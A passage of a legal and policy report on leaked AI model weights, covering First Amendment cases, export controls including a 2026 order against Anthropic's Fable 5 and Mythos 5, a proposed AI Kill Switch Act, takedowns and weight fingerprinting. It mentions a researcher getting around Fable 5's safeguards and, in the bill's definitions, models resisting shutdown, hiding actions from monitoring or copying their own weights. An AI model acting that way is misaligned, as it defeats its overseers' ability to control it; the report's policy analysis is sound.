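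The decision rested partly on the complaint's lack of detail. Defense Distributed had listed its file types without explaining what they did, and it declined a chance to add the details. The ruling may not be final. According to The Shooting Wire's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the company's co-plaintiff argues that the ruling conflicts with other courts' decisions. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition to review on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket listed no decision on whether to take the case.

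### Applying the code cases to weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment clearly does not protect weights. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but they use weights to make a machine produce answers. Even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and say what they mean. Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that handing out padlocks is not speech even though the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart.

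Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. This overstates the ruling, which left the question open, and *Corley* later extended First Amendment coverage to object code that programmers share. Mark (2025) is more cautious in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a retitled version of the paper, and an accompanying note describes the analysis as a starting point.

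The case for protection is strongest for researchers. Some need the weights to properly study how models work internally. Publishing the weights also lets others repeat an experiment, much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code for peer review. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the US government that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment, and the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits restrictions on publishing them.

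Supporters of this view can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause dismissed the remark as an aside that did not decide the case. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which are full of information but which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as tools. Rozenshtein responds similarly to the argument that weights are scientific data, saying that their main use is to run a model. Still, under Krause's test, a university group that released a small model with a paper explaining it would have a reasonable claim to protection. Someone who posted a stolen commercial model with instructions for running it would have a much weaker claim, even though both would be sharing the same kind of file.

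Other arguments start from what models write. An article in Lawfare contends that language models deserve strict scrutiny as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats a developer's training choices as editorial decisions and emphasises the public's right to receive information. Salib (2024), a law professor, disagrees, arguing that a chatbot's answers are nobody's speech because it can produce opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds. Salib would still give some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, as courts do for loudspeakers.

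Protecting a model's answers as speech would not necessarily protect its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. But he points out that most users rely on hosted models and don't need the weights. That is a good answer if the leaked model is also sold as a hosted service, but it is less convincing for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

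A court would most likely either find that the First Amendment does not cover posting a leaked model or follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that its ban still did some good, which becomes harder as copies spread. Exemptions for research would help show that the ban went no further than necessary.

### The hydrogen bomb article

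If a court treated weights as pure speech, the government would need a ruling like the one in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) to stop their publication. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered it not to publish, reasoning that a nuclear war could kill everyone and so end their right to speak. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information.

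No higher court reviewed the order, so *Progressive* is a weak precedent. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative harm from AI would meet the same standard, since the government in that case already had proof of what a hydrogen bomb could do. Evidence about hacking could be more concrete, because officials could show a judge, in private if necessary, that a model had broken into copies of real systems. Even so, an order against a popular torrent might be useless within hours, whereas the order against the magazine held for months.

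### Reposting weights that someone else stole

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is the precedent most likely to help someone who reposts a leaked model. An unknown person illegally recorded a mobile-phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. The head of a local taxpayers' group received the recording and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. Federal law forbade disclosing the contents of an illegally intercepted call, but the Supreme Court ruled for Vopper, six to three, because he had no part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully, and was publicising a matter of public concern.

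A stranger who finds the weights on a message board can usually meet the first condition. Someone who paid or encouraged the thief cannot.

It is more doubtful that the reposter acquired the weights lawfully. Receiving the tape was not a crime in itself, but knowingly receiving a stolen trade secret can be if the recipient also has the required intent. A new offence of possessing leaked weights would weaken the reposter's position further, if it survived a First Amendment challenge.

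Public concern is the hardest condition to meet. A leak of a powerful model is news, and so is evidence that the developer misled people about its safety. A reposter could argue that outsiders need the weights to check the developer's claims. But a journalist could publish test results, internal documents or examples of the model's answers without giving every reader a working copy. The Court in *Bartnicki* also expressly left open whether its reasoning applied to trade secrets, and two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was.

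Krause reads *Bartnicki* as depending on the purpose of the disclosure. Passing on the tape let people hear what the officials had said, much like handing out a pamphlet, whereas people mostly pass on weights so that others can run them. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2003, at an earlier stage of Bunner's case. It held that an order against posting DeCSS would not violate the First Amendment if trade-secret law justified it, and distinguished *Bartnicki* because the technical secrets were not a matter of public concern. Bunner won the following year, but not on free-speech grounds.

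*Bartnicki* would therefore protect most reporting about a leak, probably including short extracts from the file. It would probably not protect someone who reposts the whole model, and it does not protect the person who stole it.

### A licensing scheme with safeguards

Congress could require a licence before anyone publishes the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such scheme should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a court could strike down the whole scheme if it lacked those protections and weights turned out to be speech. If weights turn out not to be speech, the protections will only have made the agency's work somewhat less convenient.

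Mark and Scher list four safeguards that the Supreme Court has developed, largely in cases about film censors and permits: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Purely content-neutral permit systems do not need all of them.

For weights, clear standards would mean named tests with published pass marks, because a power to refuse licences "in the public interest" would give officials too much discretion. Placing the burden of proof on the agency is harder, because Mark and Scher also want developers to demonstrate that their models are safe before release. The law could meet both demands by making developers hand over test results and requiring the agency to prove the danger in court if it refused a licence.

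Missing a deadline would also do more harm with weights than with films. If a film censor misses one, the cinema shows the film and a court can still stop the next screening, but nobody can recall published weights. The agency should therefore have to issue the licence or go to court within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and publication should stay on hold for a short further period while a judge decides.

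A leaker would not apply for a licence, but a licensing scheme could still make prosecution easier because the government would not have to prove the economic motives that trade-secret law requires. However, under *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), people may ignore a licensing law that gives officials unconstitutional discretion over speech and challenge it on that ground if prosecuted. A badly drafted scheme could therefore give a leaker a defence.

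### Proportionality in the European Union

European courts focus less on whether something counts as expression than on whether the restriction is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to receive and impart information. A government may limit these rights by a clear law that pursues a legitimate aim, is capable of achieving it, and goes no further than necessary. The Charter's guarantee of free expression is at least as strong as the one in the European Convention on Human Rights, so decisions of the European Court of Human Rights matter too.

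In 2013 that court considered the convictions of two founders of The Pirate Bay, a site for finding torrents. It accepted that helping people share files was a form of expression, but found the prison sentences and damages justified because the men had knowingly helped others infringe copyright. A European court might treat leaked weights similarly. A ban with exemptions for researchers would be easier to defend than one without them.

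In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could temporarily stop newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, but only until the book went on sale in the United States. After a leak, a developer that wanted only to keep its weights secret would face the same problem, because the secret would already be out. A government trying to prevent cyberattacks would have a better argument, because each additional person who can run the model may add to the danger.

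## Export licences for weights and for access to hosted models

Governments use export licences to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from rivals. In June 2026 the US government applied export licensing to two AI models, and their developer switched both off worldwide within hours. A leaked copy would be much harder to control this way, because nobody could switch it off and export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

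### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. An exporter finds the number that fits the item, then checks whether the country, customer and use require a licence. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison.

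Emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners. If weights were controlled, a developer in San Francisco would need the same licence to give them to a Canadian colleague as to send them to Canada.

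BIS normally changes the list by publishing a rule. It can act faster by telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published material, meaning technology or software that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on the open internet normally qualifies. The European Union's dual-use rules contain a similar exemption. These exemptions protect ordinary research and publishing, and reflect how little a licence can do about information that anyone can download. Under one exception to the US exemption, BIS has since 2020 kept control of certain ready-to-print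 gun files even after someone posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for weights, but any such rule would face a free-speech challenge.

The export regulations exempt published material, but it is unclear whether a thief can "publish" a controlled file. The exemption depends on whether the public can get the material freely, and it doesn't plainly require the owner's consent. A prosecutor could argue that a theft should not cancel a control. The regulations also forbid people to store, use or pass on a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. If a leaked model stayed under control, this rule would come close to a ban on possession, and prosecutors would not have to prove the economic motive that trade-secret law requires. BIS could settle the question by amending the exemption, but it would also need to have the weights on its control list before the leak.

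### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration added weights to the export control list in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule was mainly about chips and limited how many most countries could buy. It also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, developers would need a licence to export closed weights to any country if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in a group of close allies.

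The trillion-parameter model described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a licence. If its developer used 16 trillion training tokens instead of 20 trillion, training would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. A compute threshold is easy to check but easy to stay below, and it becomes less informative as developers learn to train better models with less computation.

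The argument for controlling weights, according to an article in Just Security, is that a rival with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor. Developers have commercial reasons to place copies in data centres abroad, close to customers and cheap power. Under the rule, BIS could have required good security before a developer sent a copy there.

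The rule exempted open weights. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and closed models had historically been more capable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer would need permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them to the whole world. It also relied on a capability gap that might not last, and *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that open models have since surpassed the capabilities that the rule tried to restrict.

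Critics mostly objected to the chip limits. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, published by From the New World, argues that the limits would push poorer countries towards Chinese suppliers, but it supports the exemption for open models because those countries need cheap models they can adapt. The Trump administration complained that the rule "stifled American innovation". On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

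Lawyers disagree about whether the rule still exists. The Harvard Law Review essay treats it as gone, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie also describes 4E091 as an existing category that BIS doesn't enforce. If Mayer Brown and Reddie are right, a later administration could revive the rule quickly. BIS never enforced the control on weights, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

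### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later, the same administration restricted two models from Anthropic. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. In June 2026 a researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government.

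The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic believed the technique worked in only one specific instance and could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

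At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export either model or to release it to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed online.

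On 16 June, Bloomberg published the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports Lutnick's explanation that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. Two days later, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they called "a significant new application of export control authorities" (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

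On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. According to The Next Web, the company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes at length. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time".

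On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Lutnick had credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in his second letter, but Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

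Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's first letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when the risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries is unacceptable.

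Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the second ground. But section 744.22 names particular countries, and the lawyers know of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. A Chinese intelligence agency can easily open an account in another country, and Commerce could cite this to defend the broader restriction. But the agency could also use an American's account, so the argument would justify almost any restriction.

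A more basic objection is that Anthropic exported nothing. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it text and receives text back, without obtaining the weights, the architecture or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. All three were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

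The government's best reply is that access slowly releases the technology through distillation. The essay responds that a determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. This is a good argument against treating every user as a potential distiller, but it is weaker when applied to an account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions. A narrower order aimed at such accounts would have been easier to defend.

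Rozenshtein suggests another route, through the regulations' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A working attack program that Fable 5 wrote might qualify, and the user would plainly have received it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to build. Most answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet formula, would not qualify. Rozenshtein therefore thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

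The Harvard Law Review essay also describes the exemption for published material as a "plausible out" for Anthropic. This seems doubtful, because the exemption is for material that people can obtain and pass on. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none could download it.

Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The Treasury already forbids companies to provide certain cloud-based services to Russia, so its powers extend beyond things that cross a border. But sanctions law has its own exemption for informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. That would at least apply the same test to every developer.

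The objection looks stronger than the government's case, at least for ordinary use of a hosted model. Rozenshtein considers weights, by contrast, the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, but it would affect a developer's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who fix safety problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, warn that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the laboratories' engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, but the ban would still lock out a large number.

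### Stopping a service and stopping a file

The June order worked quickly because Anthropic either controlled every server that ran the models for its customers or had a contract with the company that did. The government needed to send only one letter, to a company with a known address and plans for a stock-market listing. That doesn't show that a similar order would work against a copied file. Anyone who had taken Fable 5's weights on 11 June could have used them throughout the shutdown, with the safeguards removed.

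Shutting down the hosted version after a leak could make matters worse. Axios reports that losing the two models weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. If a stolen copy had been circulating, its holder would have kept a powerful tool for finding software flaws while many of the people trying to fix those flaws lost theirs. A shutdown would still make sense if the hosted service were the thief's way in, or if most attackers lacked the hardware to run a copy. In other cases, a government would do better to maintain trusted defenders' access from the start. Lutnick's second letter restored it after two weeks.

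Lutnick's first letter was about foreigners, but it also cut off every American user because the provider had no means of restricting access by nationality. Developers could prepare for such orders by verifying customers' identities in advance, as banks do. They could then cut off only the users an order covers, though this would do little about borrowed accounts or help from an insider at a contractor, which is apparently how outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April.

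Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged trust in American AI. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with downloadable weights and a promise of borderless access, and a leading Japanese laboratory advertised a model as free of export-control risk. They describe both as responses to the order. Z.ai cannot have trained a large model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the marketing. A longer-term effect on customers is more plausible, because a business that fears losing its AI system without warning has a good reason to choose one it can download. Any single leak also makes less difference as the number of capable downloadable models grows.

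### What export rules can reach once weights are public

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning parts of the supply chain that a rival needs and cannot easily obtain elsewhere. Whether Khawam is right depends on the chokepoint.

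Export licences can't effectively control access to a model once its weights are published. The published file is normally exempt from the regulations, and a foreign user can get it from a server in another country. Licensing hosted access wouldn't work either, because anyone with enough GPUs can offer the same model.

Restricting the company that made the model is not much better. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies. But the list does not restrict what Americans download from a listed company. BIS added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. That may have made training slower or more expensive, but the company still published GLM-5.2 seventeen months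 later.

Hardware is the best candidate for export controls because people can copy weights for almost nothing but cannot copy GPUs. A foreign group that wanted to run 10,000 agents on the trillion-parameter model would need about 2,500 GPUs, and export rules could make that many hard to buy or rent. A November 2026 BIS rule on remote use of chips was meant to make renting them hard. A group that needed only one server would have much less trouble, especially if the server was already in its country.

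Graylin and Rosenwasser think that even the chip controls have failed, since Chinese models came closer to American ones over three years of tightening restrictions. But Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips, which weakens this evidence. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls cannot determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open weights, but that they still impose costs and delays on advanced chip manufacturing. However, controls on chip-making machines affect how many chips a country can make in future years, so they would do nothing about a model that leaked last week.

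Governments can also restrict skilled help, but this gives them less leverage. BIS already restricts Americans from supporting military-intelligence work in China, Russia and several other countries, even when the work involves no controlled item. An American consultant who fine-tuned a leaked model for a Chinese intelligence agency could therefore need a licence even though the weights were public. The rule would matter only if the agency had no staff with the same skills, which is unlikely in China but more plausible in a smaller country.

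Khawam's claim therefore holds for things that remain scarce after publication, above all large numbers of chips. Export controls can limit how widely a foreign government or company uses a leaked model, but they probably can't prevent all use.

### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

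If the bill became law, the government could control foreign access to a hosted model without arguing that the model's answers release technology. BIS would still have to make the model a controlled item. The bill would not help against a leaked copy running on the holder's own computer, because that involves no remote access. It could help if a foreigner rented controlled American chips to run the copy.

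The second bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. It would cover a company that offered a model as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The computing power for the trillion-parameter model would cost about $280 million, well above that threshold.

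The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or behaving in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order would stay in force, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

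The bill would give companies a clearer process than Anthropic had in June. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" and present the bill as an answer to that case. But the bill might not have applied, because the Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident, and the definition excludes events during structured testing. A researcher who shows that users can get around a model's safeguards has found a danger, but the model has not necessarily done anything listed in the definition.

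The bill would do even less about leaks. The incidents it covers include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the resulting order would go to the company that runs the hosted service. That company could shut down its own servers but not a copy the model had sent elsewhere. A small business that hosted a stolen copy would fall below the revenue threshold, and a private user would not be covered.

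Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

### China's draft controls

China is home to several of the leading publishers of open weights, so its export rules could have more effect on published models than America's. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI developers to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise to leave open models alone. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and that the Chinese government routinely insists on both aims even when they conflict.

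On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft is nearly the reverse of the American order in June. China would control where the model itself goes, which is closer to the traditional idea of an export.

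The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and provides simplified licensing for open-source exports. If the draft requires a Chinese company to get one of these licences before publishing a restricted model, the government could stop the release while the company still had the only copies. The American rule of January 2025 exempted open weights altogether, so the US government could not have used it to stop such a release.

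China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

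## Finding copies and removing them from websites and clouds

In the first hours after a leak, a developer's quickest remedy is to ask websites to delete the copies. This doesn't require a court order, and the large American hosts handle such requests every day. The requests work fairly well on those sites but poorly elsewhere, and they depend on someone recognising each copy, which becomes harder once people alter the file.

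### From notice to removal

Requests to remove weights usually rely on copyright, even though US copyright probably does not cover weights. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) shields a website from damages for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a proper notice from the copyright owner. Damages can reach $150,000 for a single work, so hosts have a strong reason to comply. A host could safely refuse if copyright did not cover the weights, but it would gain little by taking that risk for a stranger's upload.

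GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, stores each project in an online folder called a repository. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* requires the copyright owner or an agent to identify the work and the infringing copy, under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is valid. If the owner claims that the whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it without waiting for a reply. If only some files infringe, the user has about one business day to remove them. A user who thinks the owner is mistaken can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material unless the owner sues within 10 to 14 days. If a user sent a counter notice over leaked weights, the developer would have to sue on a doubtful copyright claim or let GitHub restore the file.

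A fork is one user's copy of another user's repository. GitHub normally disables only the forks that the copyright owner lists. But it may disable every fork in a network of more than 100 if the owner swears that they have reviewed a representative number and believe most of the forks infringe.

Meta (2023) used this shortcut about two and a half weeks after the LLaMA torrent appeared. Its agent, OpSec Online, named one repository, llama-dl, and GitHub disabled 403. Because llama-dl was a script for downloading the weights from another server, users lost a convenient way to get the model, but the torrent still worked. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

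Hugging Face treated one of Meta's requests more like a dispute. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced an investigation on the company's behalf and asked both Meta and the repository's owner to comment, in public if possible. This is fairer to the person who posted the material, but people may keep downloading it during the discussion.

Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 led to a much larger takedown, most of it unintended. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a file in the release pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on the company's cloud storage. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that copies spread on GitHub before Anthropic could delete the original. After Anthropic sent GitHub a notice, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

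Anthropic's notice named a repository in the same fork network as the company's own public Claude Code repository, so the notice also affected thousands of users who had copied only what Anthropic meant to publish. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns*, the company withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of the total. GitHub restored the others, but a small business that relied on one of them would have lost access to it in the meantime.

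Congress could avoid the copyright problem by creating a separate duty to remove leaked weights. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. An EU regulation gives hosts one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. A 500 GB model takes about eleven hours to download over a home connection, so a one-hour deadline would stop most home users from finishing, but a 48-hour deadline would not. Someone with a data-centre connection needs only seven minutes and could finish before either deadline.

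### Where the copies go

Even a prompt takedown may miss the stolen files. On 20 November 2026 someone distributed a stolen build of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and the next day a project for running the game on PCs appeared on GitHub. According to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026), GitHub disabled the project and all its forks, 3,007 repositories in total, after a notice from the publisher, Take-Two. But the project needed the stolen files to work, and the takedown did not remove them from anyone who already had them.

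The Claude Code files also moved to sites that are harder to reach. Corsummit, a website citing the news outlet Decrypt, reports that copies appeared on decentralised code-sharing platforms within minutes of the takedowns. Nobody seems to have published a count of the surviving copies. The figure in The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* probably includes the forks that GitHub later restored.

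One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the leaked code in other languages. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, explains that copyright covers code as written but not what the code does, so a rewrite is generally lawful. Nobody can rewrite a trillion weights in the same way. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which takes far more computing power and produces a model that may be worse than the original. Rewriting is therefore less of an obstacle to takedowns of weights than to takedowns of code, although people willing to share the original file don't need to rewrite it.

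Microsoft had a similar problem in 2024 after publishing its model WizardLM 2. It withdrew the model within hours because it had forgotten to run a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Files on a popular page can spread quickly. The security blog Hive Security describes a malicious upload to Hugging Face in May 2026 that recorded over 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the file was much smaller than a large model.

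Torrents have no central host that a developer can notify. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives* describes HuggingBay and Llama Garden, two sites that help people find torrents of model weights. They have attracted attention because some users distrust Nvidia's plans to buy Hugging Face. Sharing open models this way is lawful, but people can share leaked models the same way. A developer can ask such sites and search engines to remove links. It can also see the internet addresses of people sharing the file, unless they hide them. A torrent stops working if nobody with a complete copy stays online, which could happen to an obscure 500 GB model but probably not to one of the best models.

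Copies could also stay up on foreign hosts, because the DMCA is American law. EU law also requires hosts to act on notices and covers all illegal content. An American developer would have less influence over ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, especially if the Chinese government welcomed the leak.

### Recognising a copy

The simplest check is to compare hashes, short codes that each identify an exact file. Hugging Face already records one for each large file it stores, so it could find and block identical copies with almost no extra work. False alarms are practically impossible, but the check misses any altered or quantised copy.

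Model fingerprints tolerate such changes because they measure how similar two models are. One kind compares the weights directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the fact that most modern models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the data passing through. They multiply the weight matrices within a block to get a single square matrix, M. Training gives M a similar pattern along its diagonal in every model, so they subtract that pattern:

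R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, is specific to the model and its descendants. The final score is the average similarity of the two models' remainders, which is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Reordering a block's internal units is a common way to disguise a copy, but it doesn't change M, so it doesn't change the score.

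Thakur and Khoury tested the method on 45 pairs of small language models with about 30 million parameters each. In 21 pairs, one model was derived from the other by fine-tuning, quantisation or deleting some weights. The other 24 pairs were unrelated and included distilled models, which the method is not meant to detect. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, so a suitable cut-off would have identified all 21 with no false alarms.

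*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for identifying the parent model from which another was derived, and tests it on full-sized public models. The tool samples weights from the same positions in each model, along with some summary statistics, so it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB file and takes about two minutes. It identified the correct parent of all 13 models in the main test, including models with extensive further training, and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. A 4-bit copy of one model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. The direct comparison failed on some other 4-bit formats, and the tool gave no verdict in those cases.

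These results are encouraging, but the test was small for a tool that might search a whole website. Finding no false alarms in 107 comparisons is consistent with a false alarm rate of almost 3%. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million model repositories, so even a rate of 0.1% would flag about 2,900 repositories that don't contain a copy. People would have to review each match before removing anything. The scanning would be manageable, since 1,000 computers could finish it in about four days at two minutes per repository.

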